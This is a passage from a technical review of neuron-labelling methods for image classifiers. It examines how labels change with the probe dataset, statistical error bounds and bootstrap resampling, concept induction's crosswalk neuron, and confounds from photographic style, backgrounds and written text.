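| 198 | 0.064 | 0.001 | ceiling | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| 289 | 0.049 | 0.0 | food | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| 360 | 0.048 | 0.0 | bird | 0.041 | 0.0 |

Seven of the network's neurons are labelled pool table on ADE20k. The label may be right for neuron 446, whose score is among the highest in the whole list, but it looks doubtful for neuron 360, which scores 0.048.

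### Missing names and rare concepts

The simplest explanation for a changed label is that one dataset lacks the word. Nine of the 69 neurons are labelled "bus" on Pascal, and all nine have an IoU of 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k. The same is true of the neurons labelled "TV monitor" (seven), "train" (five) and "airplane" (four). It would be odd if none of these neurons ever overlapped with a bus or an airplane in nearly 20,000 pictures of scenes, and on ADE20k the method assigns the labels "autobus", "computer", "railroad train" and "plane" instead. The Pascal words were therefore probably missing from ADE20k's outlines.

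A missing synonym explains harmless label changes such as "autobus" to "bus", but it can't explain the change for neuron 257, which scored 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal. On ADE20k, the neuron scored just 0.042 for "tent" and even lower for "autobus", although that label was available and other neurons received it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the labels differ because concepts occur at different rates in the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (roughly 100). The datasets also depict the same scenes differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole bedroom.

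The supplement also includes a rough measure of how far each dataset is from the network's training images. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's final layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original scene predictions. On new images from the same dataset, the retrained layer agreed with the original 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. By this measure, ADE20k is closer than Pascal to Places365, but still not very close.

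Base rates have a strong effect because the method always marks the strongest 0.5% of positions in a dataset as active, so the activation threshold depends on the dataset. For example, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 10 on pool tables, 6 on horses and at most 2 on everything else. If two probe datasets each have a million positions, the method marks 5,000 as active in each.

| Probe dataset | Positions with pool tables | Positions with horses | IoU for "pool table" | IoU for "horse" |
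|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rooms | 4,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Mostly animals | 10 | 8,000 | 0.002 | 0.62 |

In the room images, the 5,000 active positions consist of all 4,000 with pool tables, all 100 with horses and 900 others. In the animal images, pool tables are so scarce that horses fill almost all 5,000. The neuron is the same in both rows, but its label changes from "pool table" to "horse".

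The real scores fit this account. On ADE20k, the IoU for "horse" is 0.016 for neuron 183, 0.014 for neuron 185 and 0.011 for neuron 239. On Pascal, it is 0.187, 0.153 and 0.171. These scores are 10 to 16 times higher, as one would expect if all three neurons respond to horses and horses fill much more of Pascal. Neuron 446's IoU for "pool table" falls from 0.193 on ADE20k to 0.006 on Pascal, probably because Pascal has hardly any pool tables.

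Neuron 185 is an especially clear example of the competition for the 0.5%. Its ADE20k label was "chair", but its score for "chair" dropped from 0.077 on ADE20k to 0.011 on Pascal. Chairs are nearly as common in Pascal (a base rate of 13.5%, against 16.7% in ADE20k), so scarcity can hardly explain the drop. More likely, horses activate the neuron more strongly than chairs do and took up most of the active positions once there were enough of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report the thresholds or the share of pixels that each concept fills, which are the data needed to check this.

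### Could the neurons have two meanings?

If a neuron responds to both pool tables and horses, each label is correct but incomplete. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked each neuron's scores for both of its labels on both datasets. Both labels passed 0.04 on the same dataset in only seven of the 69 cases. One of the seven, neuron 337, scored 0.053 for "water" and 0.109 for "boat" on Pascal. The researchers concluded that polysemantic neurons did not explain the changed labels.

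This check is too weak for that conclusion, and seven is better read as a minimum. The invented neuron responds to both pool tables and horses by construction, yet it fails the check on both datasets, scoring 0.02 for "horse" among the rooms and 0.002 for "pool table" among the animals. A second concept can pass only where it is common enough in the dataset. The check is weaker still when a dataset lacks the concept's name. Neuron 309 was labelled "washer" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, and its score for "bus" on ADE20k is 0.0. The table doesn't give its score for "autobus", ADE20k's name for buses, so it doesn't show whether the neuron responded to them. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the label from each dataset has a score that rounds to zero on the other.

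Both names might also come from a single property that neither describes. Across the two datasets, neurons 185, 239 and 483 got the labels "chair", "pool table", "swivel chair" and "horse". Most of these things have a broad body on legs, and a neuron that detects that shape would get all of these labels. This is only a guess, but pictures of tables with the legs cropped out, or of horses standing in deep grass, would test it far better than another IoU score.

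Explanations that don't label neurons also depend on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the network's scene class from the concepts outlined in a picture. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while with Pascal they were plaything and road.

### A bound on the error of a label

A label could also change by chance if the probe dataset has too few images. Yan and colleagues worked out how large that error can be. Their theorem compares the measured similarity between a neuron and a concept on the probe dataset with its true value, which is the similarity on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The theorem assumes that the list of candidate concepts is finite and that the probe images are independent draws from one distribution.

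Accuracy is the simplest measure of similarity. It is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, either because the neuron is active and the concept present or because neither is the case. For a single concept and n images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy is off by no more than

r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

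The method picks the best of many concepts, and any of their scores could be off. With |C| concepts on the list, Yan and colleagues therefore allow each one only a share δ/|C| of the total risk. For 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm becomes ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) = ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6. Then

r = √( 10.6 / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.010

With 95% confidence, all 1,000 measured accuracies are within r, about 0.010, of their true values. The chosen concept's true accuracy is therefore at most 2r, or about 0.021, below that of the best concept on the list, since chance may have raised the chosen concept's score by up to r and lowered the best concept's score by up to r.

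AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Its error depends on ρ, the share of images that show the concept:

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

A concept with a frequency of 0.001 appears in 50 of the 50,000 images. The error bound is then about 0.33, so a measured AUROC of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value of 0.5. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 53 million images. Actual errors are usually smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, quadrupling the number of images halved the error, as the theorem predicts.

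Accuracy has a small estimation error here, but it hardly distinguishes the candidate concepts. One simulated neuron is active on 5% of images, including 90% of those that show its concept, which has a frequency of 0.001. Its accuracy for that concept is 0.9508. Its accuracy for a concept that appears in no image would be 0.9500, because the neuron is inactive on 95% of images. The difference of 0.0008 is far below the error of 0.010.

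IoU distinguishes them better but is harder to estimate. It uses only the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present, about 2,500 of the 50,000 in this example. The error bound is 0.046, more than twice the true IoU of 0.018. These figures treat each image as one unit, whereas network dissection counts pixels. There are many more pixels than images, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the formula can't just use the pixel count.

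### Resampling the probe dataset

Yan and colleagues used the bootstrap, a general statistical method, to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the particular images in the probe dataset. They drew n images at random with replacement from a probe dataset of n images, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They labelled the neuron on this new dataset, repeated the procedure 100 times and counted how often each label appeared. Starting with the most frequent, they added labels to a set until it covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. This gives the neuron a small set of candidate names instead of one.

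On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, network dissection gave a neuron its most frequent label in 79.2% of runs on average, and an average of 2.08 labels covered 90% of runs. CLIP-Dissect, which replaces the outlines with a vision-language model, was less stable, at 66.9% and 3.11 labels. Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable because it uses location. But its stability varies greatly between networks, with the top label appearing in 91.3% of runs on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and 27.8% on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. A label for a ConvNeXt-Base neuron from a single run therefore deserves little trust. The bootstrap can reveal such instability with little extra computation. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network processes each image only once.

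Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that this concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by some fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they are independent only once the probe dataset is fixed. If the original 50,000 photographs were an unrepresentative sample, all 100 runs would share the resulting error, so the stated probability looks too high.

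A confounded dataset is a more serious problem, because the label can be wrong even when chance plays no part. Suppose a neuron responds only to blurred backgrounds. The probe dataset has 10,000 photographs, and 400 of them have a blurred background. Bees appear in 380 of those 400 and in 20 other photographs. The list of 1,000 concepts includes "bee" but has no word for blur. The IoU for "bee" is 380 / 420, or about 0.90. Suppose the next best concept scores 0.2.

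Each bootstrap dataset will have roughly 400 blurred photographs, nearly all with bees, so "bee" will have the highest IoU in all 100 runs and will be the only label in the set. With about 400 images counting towards the IoU, the error is at most 0.12, so the true IoU is at least 0.78 for "bee" and at most 0.32 for any other concept. These results are mathematically correct, and "bee" is the best available name for photographs taken in this way, though not for others.

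The mistake comes from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that images are sampled from one distribution, so "true similarity" reflects that distribution's correlations, including the one between bees and blurred backgrounds. More photographs from the same source reduce the chance error but don't remove the correlation. The theorem also assumes that the right concept is on the list, which is false here. Adding "blurred background" would help in this example, because that concept would have an IoU of 1 in every run. It would not help if every bee had a blurred background and nothing else did, because the two names would then apply to the same images. There would be no margin between their scores, so the guarantee would not apply.

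Neuron 239 would probably behave like the blur neuron in a bootstrap test, though nobody appears to have run one on it. A hundred resamples of ADE20k would all contain pool tables and few horses, so "pool table" might well win most runs. A hundred resamples of Pascal would all contain horses and almost no pool tables, so "horse" might well win most of those. Each resample would draw from only one dataset. The comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues exposed the problem because it used two datasets from different distributions.

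Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the one used to train the network. For the scene classifier, this favours ADE20k over Pascal, which suits someone who wants to know what a neuron responds to in the network's usual inputs. But a similar probe dataset also reproduces any confound in the training images, so a neuron that learned to detect the blur behind bees would be labelled "bee" again.

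## The crosswalk neuron and the effect of photographic style

One way to avoid the confounds of a probe dataset is to propose a neuron's label using one set of images and test it on another. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) does this for the 64 neurons of one layer, using a method called concept induction. Its main example is neuron 1, labelled "cross_walk". Most web pictures of crosswalks activated the neuron, but among those that didn't, most of the examples shown in the paper are computer-generated. The neuron may therefore respond to how a picture was made as well as to what it shows.

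### How concept induction proposes a label

Dalal and colleagues trained ResNet50V2, a 50-layer convolutional network, to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "street", "highway", "kitchen" and "bedroom". It reached 86% accuracy on validation images. The 64 neurons form its last hidden layer, which is fully connected ("dense"). Labelling a neuron takes four steps:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and find the neuron's highest activation. For neuron 1 this is 10.90.
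2. Put every image with at least 80% of that value (8.72 for neuron 1) into a positive set and every image with at most 20% (2.18) into a negative set. Ignore the rest.
3. Take the list of objects that people marked in each image, and link each object to the class of the same name in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia.
4. Let a reasoning program called ECII search the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive images and not the negative ones.

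ECII ranks its answers by coverage:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / all images in the two sets

The top answer for neuron 1 was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994, and "bushes, bush" came third with 0.993. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because if 10 images are positive and 990 are negative, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. Neuron 60 got the label "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 web pictures found with those words activated it.

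### The test on web pictures

Because coverage is so weak, the method depends on its second stage, in which Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and downloaded the results. The search for "cross_walk" returned 233 pictures, of which they used 186 for a first check and kept 47 for a statistical test. Neuron 1 activated for 165 of the 186 pictures (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the pictures found with other neurons' labels.

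The paper counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found with it activate the neuron, regardless of how many other pictures do. Twenty neurons passed. One was neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a road), which was activated by 95.5% of the pictures found with its label but also by 85.0% of the others. A stricter statistical test ranks all the held-out pictures by activation and checks whether those found with the label rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 passed, and neuron 1 passed easily. But the comparison pictures show night tables, saucepans, skyscrapers and so on, and a neuron that responded to streets in general would also respond more strongly to crosswalk pictures than to most of those.

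Dalal and colleagues say a picture activates a neuron when it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but they can't have used that definition for these percentages. They report that 43 of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures activated neuron 1, with a mean activation of 4.17 over all 47. If those 43 pictures had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the mean would be at least 7.98. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) confirms this, because it lists the original percentages for several neurons in a column for any activation above zero. The 88.7% therefore includes pictures that activated the neuron only faintly.

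The error-margin paper also gives the share of crosswalk-free pictures that exceed higher thresholds. One column covers web pictures, and the other covers ADE20K photographs, for which paid workers had filled in missing object labels.

| Activation of neuron 1 | Web pictures without a crosswalk | ADE20K photographs without a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| above 20% of maximum | 6.8% | 16.4% |
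| above 40% of maximum | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| above 60% of maximum | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The web column supports the label. Half of the held-out crosswalk pictures had activations above 4.13, which is 38% of the maximum, and very few other web pictures got that high. The ADE20K column supports it less, because nearly half (9.8 out of 21.5) of the photographs that activate the neuron but contain no crosswalk exceed 40% of the maximum, compared with about one in twenty on the web. If both columns use the same maximum, something about ADE20K photographs other than crosswalks activates this neuron strongly. The ADE20K photographs may contain more streets, or the neuron may respond more strongly to pictures that look like its training images.

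Dalal and colleagues treat these percentages as the chance that a detection is wrong, which confuses the false-alarm rate with precision. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures show a crosswalk. At the zero threshold, neuron 1 activates for about 44 of them and for about 268 of the other 950, so 86% of the detections are wrong, not 28%.

### Renderings, bushes and street scenes

Dalal and colleagues noticed that most of their example crosswalk pictures that didn't activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, whereas ADE20K consists of photographs. One shows mostly sky and a crosswalk sign, with no view of the ground. Pictures without a crosswalk that did activate the neuron came from searches such as "central_reservation", "road and car" and "fire_hydrant". The researchers conjectured that other parts of the road had activated it. Several of these pictures also show bushes or other plants. ECII's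 third answer was "bushes, bush", and 48% of the pictures found with that search activated the neuron.

The renderings are a good clue but weak evidence, because we also need to know how many renderings didn't fail. Twenty-one of the 186 pictures failed. Suppose 15 of those were renderings. The table shows two possible totals for the renderings the search returned.

| Renderings among the 186 pictures | Renderings that activate the neuron | Photographs that activate the neuron |
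|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 of 40 (63%) | 140 of 146 (96%) |
| 130 | 115 of 130 (88%) | 50 of 56 (89%) |

Style makes a large difference in the first row but none in the second, where most of the failures are still renderings. Dalal and colleagues don't give the number of renderings that activated the neuron, so we can't tell from their examples which case applies.

Other labelling methods produced different labels for the neuron. In a follow-up paper, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) gave the lists of marked objects to GPT-4, a language model, and asked what distinguished the positive images. They also ran CLIP-Dissect with a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words. They then tested each label on web pictures as before.

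| Method | Label for neuron 1 | Pictures of the label that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4 | Street Scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |

The label "Restaurants" is clearly wrong, but "Street Scene" fits the neuron as well as "cross_walk" does. On the held-out pictures, the median activation was 4.20 for street scenes and 4.13 for crosswalks. Each set probably contains many pictures that would fit the other label, since most crosswalks are on streets and many street photographs include a crosswalk.

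Four interpretations of the neuron remain plausible. It may respond to crosswalks in any kind of picture, to crosswalks only in photographs, to street scenes in general, or to outdoor photographs with or without a street. A small set of matched pictures would distinguish these interpretations, and the table gives the activation each one predicts.

| Reading | Photograph of a street with a crosswalk | Same photograph, stripes painted out | Rendering of the same street with its crosswalk | Photograph of bushes, no road |
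|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | high | low | high | low |
| Photographed crosswalk | high | low | low | low |
| Street scene | high | high | high | low |
| Outdoor photograph | high | high | low | high |

No two rows are the same, so a few dozen sets of such pictures could rule out most of the readings. No reading fits the existing results perfectly. The 48% for bushes is too high for a pure crosswalk neuron, unless many of the bushes stood beside a road, and too low for a neuron that responds to every outdoor photograph. It seems most likely that the neuron responds mainly to crosswalks or streets and a little to greenery.

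There is reason to doubt that the neuron detects photographs as such. All ten scene classes consist of photographs, so detecting them would not have helped the network tell a street from a kitchen. The neuron's response could still depend indirectly on style. If the network learned to recognise asphalt and worn paint only from photographs, the smooth grey road of a rendering may not activate the same filters. Style would then limit which images the label holds for, even though the neuron does not detect style itself. Bushes, by contrast, are common along streets and rare in bathrooms, so the network could well use them as evidence of a street.

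### The replication on SUN2012

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with a different convolutional network, InceptionV3, on SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs with marked objects. They again labelled 64 neurons in a dense layer and confirmed 32 of the labels, compared with 20 on ADE20K. Of those 32, 29 also passed the statistical test, and the three that failed were "cars" for neuron 28, "plant" for neuron 40 and "field" for neuron 50.

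A crosswalk neuron turned up again. Of the 80 web pictures found by searching for "crosswalk", 65 (81.25%) activated neuron 47, one more than required to pass. Of the 20 held-out crosswalk pictures, 95% activated it, compared with 22.9% of other pictures.

The label "snowy_mountain" for neuron 0 looks less reliable, since the figure for non-target images is 52.57%. But Sen Sarma and colleagues define this figure oddly, as the share of the label's own pictures that activate a different neuron. Taken literally, it would measure how other neurons respond to snowy mountains and wouldn't show what else activates neuron 0.

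Their results show that they must have used the older definition, the share of other pictures that activate this neuron at all. For neuron 0, that share is 53.02% on the held-out pictures. The median activation for pictures of other things is 0.23, slightly above zero, as expected if slightly more than half of them have an activation above zero. The same pattern holds for all 32 confirmed neurons, with a median of 0.00 whenever the share is below 50% and a positive median whenever it is above. The threshold can't have been 80% of the maximum, because neuron 0's median for other pictures would then be close to the maximum. It is only 0.23, while the median for snowy mountains is 5.99.

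So about half of all pictures of other things activate neuron 0 at least faintly, but snowy mountains activate it far more strongly. The label is therefore better than the 52.57% figure suggests, but it is also less surprising than it looks, because "mountain snowy" was one of the ten classes that the network had learned to recognise. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons have the label "snowy_mountain", and another has "snow, mountain". A neuron in the last hidden layer that helps to predict a class will usually respond to pictures of that class, whichever of their shared properties it has picked up. Pictures of snowy mountains share large white areas, blue sky and distant views, among other things. Testing the neuron on pictures of a bare mountain and of a snow-covered car park would help to show which properties it responds to.

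The replication is good evidence that the procedure works on another network and dataset. It is weaker evidence that the labels are free of confounds, because nine of its ten scene classes were also in the ADE20K study, and both studies used lists of marked objects to propose labels and Google Images to test them.

### A blur neuron that passes as a wildlife neuron

A numerical example shows how well a wrong label can score when style and content are correlated. In it, the invented neuron that looked like a detector of small wildlife responds only to blurred backgrounds, with an activation of 1 if the background is blurred and 0 if it is sharp. The probe dataset has 1,000 images.

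| | Blurred background | Sharp background |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 90 | 10 |
| No wildlife | 90 | 810 |

The neuron is active on 180 images, and 90 of them show wildlife. For the label "wildlife", the scores are

precision = 90 / 180 = 50%

recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

IoU = 90 / (90 + 90 + 10) = 0.47

For AUROC, a tie counts as half. A random wildlife image is blurred with probability 0.9 and a random image of something else is sharp with probability 0.9, so

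AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

These scores are good even though the label is wrong. The neuron would also pass the test that neuron 1 passed, and by a wider margin. If web pictures have the same mix of styles, 90% of wildlife pictures and 10% of other pictures would activate it, compared with 88.7% and 28.9% for the crosswalk neuron. The right label, "blurred background", would again be chosen only if it were on the list.

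The ten wildlife images with sharp backgrounds contradict the label. A researcher who looked at the images that failed to activate the neuron would notice that all ten have sharp backgrounds, much as Dalal and colleagues noticed the renderings.

A stronger test crosses the two factors, with 250 images for each combination. Cars can stand in for everything that isn't wildlife.

| | Blurred background | Sharp background |
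|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | activation 1 | activation 0 |
| Cars | activation 1 | activation 0 |

Swapping wildlife for cars now leaves the activation unchanged, while sharpening the background lowers it from 1 to 0. AUROC for "wildlife" falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the value for guessing. The other scores are harder to interpret. Precision is still 50%, but wildlife now makes up half of the images instead of a tenth, so wildlife is no more likely when the neuron is active. IoU falls only to 250 / 750, or 0.33, the same as for a neuron that fires at random on half the images. Comparing the four average activations directly is therefore safer than calculating one score for the whole set.

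The four averages also reveal neurons that need both properties. A neuron that responded only to wildlife in front of a blurred background would have an activation of 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three. Calling it a wildlife neuron or a blur neuron would be equally misleading. Under the "photographed crosswalk" reading, neuron 1 similarly needs both a crosswalk and a photograph.

### Why style goes unnoticed

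Photographic style rarely appears among the candidate labels. The hierarchy behind concept induction has about 2 million classes, and some may well concern photography, but the program links an image to the hierarchy only through the objects marked in it, and nobody marked "soft focus" or "flat lighting" as an object in ADE20K. Dalal and colleagues think lines, round shapes, contrasts and colours probably also cause activations, and suggest adding such properties to the background knowledge. Network dissection includes colours and textures, but its list is still mostly things and places. CLIP-Dissect's word list isn't limited to objects, and one neuron was labelled "furnished", but it is hard to find a common English word for a particular depth of field.

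Photos within a class also tend to share a style, so even a long list of labels may not be enough. Web searches can return photos in that same style, because people who upload pictures of bees usually photograph them the same way.

A web search can also return pictures in a different photographic style, which can make a reasonable label fail. Neuron 20 was labeled "fire_hydrant", but only 5.7% of web pictures of fire hydrants activated it, while 68.9% of pictures found with GPT-4's label, "Street Scene", did. This is probably because a search for fire hydrants returns close-ups, whereas in ADE20K a hydrant is a small object at the edge of a street. The neuron was probably responding to the street around the hydrant. Rejecting "fire_hydrant" was therefore correct, but the test would also reject the label of a true hydrant detector that worked only on small, distant hydrants.

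One remedy is to add visual properties to the list. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, point out that earlier concept induction could identify the objects associated with a neuron's activations but not the visual properties. They replaced the lists of objects with measurements of small patches from farm and plant images. These include counts of edges, Gabor filters (which measure texture at several scales and angles) and Tamura features (which approximate how coarse, contrasty or directional a texture looks). They tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a measurement on new images and validated 13,164, or 27.4%. The validation rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones.

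Such a vocabulary could describe the invented blur neuron correctly, for example as responding to patches with few edges. The low rate in deep layers suggests it would work less well for neurons close to the output, like the crosswalk neuron. A validated pair is still a correlation, so "few edges" and "wildlife" would both pass validation if nearly all wildlife pictures were blurred.

### Studies that vary style and hold content fixed

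Some recent work uses images that show similar content in several styles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines a network that processes images of runways during an aircraft's approach. The four parts of the dataset show these approaches in different visual styles, from sources such as a flight simulator and online maps. Instead of single neurons, the study examines atoms, which are patterns across many neurons. A training procedure finds a set of atoms that can describe any image patch using only a few of them.

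An atom counts as content, such as the shape or markings of a runway, if it is active at roughly the same rate in all four parts, and as style, such as the colours or textures of one simulator, if it is active mainly in one or two. The same rule would work for single neurons, but it can find only styles that differ between the sources. A blur neuron would count as style if only one of the four sources had soft backgrounds, but as content if all four did. The rule also assumes that the sources show similar scenes. If one of them had far more airports in deserts, an atom for sand would wrongly count as style.

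Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, control the scenes more tightly. They render each photograph of a scene in many artistic styles. Every test image shares its content (the objects, their shapes and their layout) with exactly 99 others and its style (texture, colours and artistic rendering) with another 99, as in a grid of 100 scenes by 100 styles.

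Saha and colleagues then ask whether a vision network represents content and style separately. In the strictest form of separation, one group of neurons would carry content and another would carry style. In a looser form, the two are separate only after a rotation or another reversible linear transformation, which replaces the neurons with weighted combinations of them. To find such combinations, they train the transformation so that images of the same scene are close together in one group of combinations and images in the same style are close together in another. They test it on new images by finding each image's nearest neighbours in each group and counting how many share its content or its style.

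Content and style did separate in this way, although the same neurons carried both. A case with two neurons shows how this is possible. Let c measure some aspect of the content and s some aspect of the style, and suppose that

neuron A = c + s

neuron B = c − s

Both neurons change when the style changes, so a label that mentions only content would be wrong for either one. But their sum is 2c, which depends only on content, and their difference is 2s, which depends only on style. Later layers compute weighted sums, so they can use c without being affected by s. A style-dependent neuron therefore doesn't prove that the network's answer depends on style. If neuron 1 responds weakly to rendered crosswalks, other neurons may compensate, and the network may still recognise the street.

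The artistic styles in this study differ from the photographic styles that confound most neuron labels. Rendering a street as a watercolour changes its textures and colours but not its framing, which would count as layout, and therefore as content, under Saha and colleagues' definition. Heavy stylisation can also damage the content, for instance by smearing a crosswalk's stripes until they are no longer visible. The blur neuron could be tested more simply with two photographs of the same bee from the same spot, one taken at a wide aperture and one at a narrow aperture. Image generators can supply such pairs where nobody has photographed them.

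## Neurons that learned the background or the writing in the picture

When an object often appears with a particular background or text in the training images, "background" or "text" can be the right label for a neuron that seems to detect the object. Natural photographs rarely show which property a network has learned, so the easiest case to interpret is one where researchers added the confound themselves.

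### Class names written on the training images

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of a neuron from the image regions that activate it most. To test whether such descriptions could help repair a network, the researchers trained a ResNet18 on 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the top-left corner of half the images. This setup imitates a weakness of models trained on images and text together, which can classify an apple as an iPod if someone writes "iPod" on it.

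The test set had 100 images per class, each with a randomly chosen class name written on it, so the name was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% on test data without the misleading names.

MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined contained the word "text", "word" or "letter". Some of the 300 would probably have appeared without the planted names, since many ordinary photographs contain writing. The paper's example of a text neuron responds to the written words "airline" and "truck". A class profile computed on the training images might well have ranked trucks near the top and led to the label "truck". MILAN had an advantage over such a profile because its input included which part of each picture activated the neuron.

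The researchers then ablated each text neuron separately and measured the effect on validation images held out from the training set. Next they ablated the neurons one after another, starting with those whose ablation had the least effect.

| Text neurons removed | Accuracy with misleading names |
|---|---|
| none | 58.8% |
| 8 (number chosen on validation images) | 61.9% |
| 13 (number chosen on the test images) | 63.7% |

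The 61.9% figure is fairer, because someone repairing a real network would not have the misleading test images. As a control, the researchers ranked all neurons in the same way, regardless of their descriptions, and removed them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the descriptions helped find the neurons that caused the errors.

Even removing 13 neurons recovered less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading names. The order of removal may partly explain this. Half of the validation images carry the correct class name, so a neuron that is good at detecting written names raises accuracy on those images. It therefore ranks as important and stays in the network, even though it does the most damage when the name is wrong.

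### Fingers in the tench photographs

ImageNet has confounds of this kind that nobody planted. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced a network called BagNet, which computes a score for every class from each small patch of a picture separately. It then averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among its five highest scores for 87.6% of images. Because the final score is an average, one can calculate each patch's contribution exactly.

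Brendel and Bethge collected the patches that raised each class score most. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers often pose with their catch, so a hand is a good sign that an ImageNet picture shows a tench. For book jackets, the top patches showed the text on the cover, and text on T-shirts and websites also raised the book jacket score. One picture of a miniskirt had such prominent lettering that it was classified as a book jacket, much as a written name misled the ResNet18.

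The tench score is the activation of an output neuron, which is named after the training label "tench" because its job is to score that class. The name is correct for that job but is an incomplete description of what activates the neuron, because a hand without a fish would activate it too.

VGG-16's class scores had a correlation of 0.88 with BagNet's, and covering the patches that mattered most to BagNet also lowered the confidence of four ordinary networks. The deeper ones lost less, however, and a network that sees whole fish may depend less on hands than BagNet does. The blog AI Weirdness describes a similar effect in BigGAN, an image generator also trained on ImageNet. BigGAN's tenches are greenish fish bodies held by people with far too many fingers, and many of its "microphones" are human figures under stage lights with no visible microphone. BigGAN works quite differently from BagNet,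 so both errors probably come from the training photographs.

BagNet did not use every part of the surroundings. In a picture of a deer, it largely ignored the forest.

### Classifying pictures without the object

Researchers can measure the influence of backgrounds more directly by removing the object from a picture and testing whether the network still predicts the object's class. The results depend heavily on what replaces the object and on whether the researchers train a new network on the altered pictures.

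| Test | Number of classes | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained only on backgrounds | 1,000 | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| Various networks trained only on backgrounds | 9 | about 40–50% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet networks, object's box filled with background | 9 | 11.9–20.7% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet networks, object painted white | 1,000 | 0.9–5.9% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet networks, object replaced by a realistic fill | 1,000 | 13.3% on average | 0.1% |

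The first result comes from *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016), which also tested people on the background pictures. People had about two minutes for each picture, and AlexNet beat them by a wide margin. When only the object was visible, people did better than the network. Backgrounds evidently contain information about the class that people make little use of.

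A network trained only on backgrounds shows how much they reveal about the class, but an ordinary network might not use all of that information. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of network on nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. The networks trained on backgrounds were right about 40–50% of the time. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did only slightly better than guessing on background pictures, with at most 20.7% right.

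Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, painted the object white in 31,801 ImageNet photographs and tested 32 networks. Accuracy was 0.89% for the small ResNet-18 and 5.88% for a very large network trained on far more images. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, filled the gap with an image-editing network, so that the picture looked like an ordinary scene. Their six main networks still chose the removed object's class for 13.3% of these pictures. This figure may be higher because the pictures look natural, whereas a large white patch is itself a strange object, or because traces of the original object remain around the edges of the fill.

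Wrong answers are also informative. In the tests by Bersch and colleagues, about a quarter of them were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times the share expected by chance.

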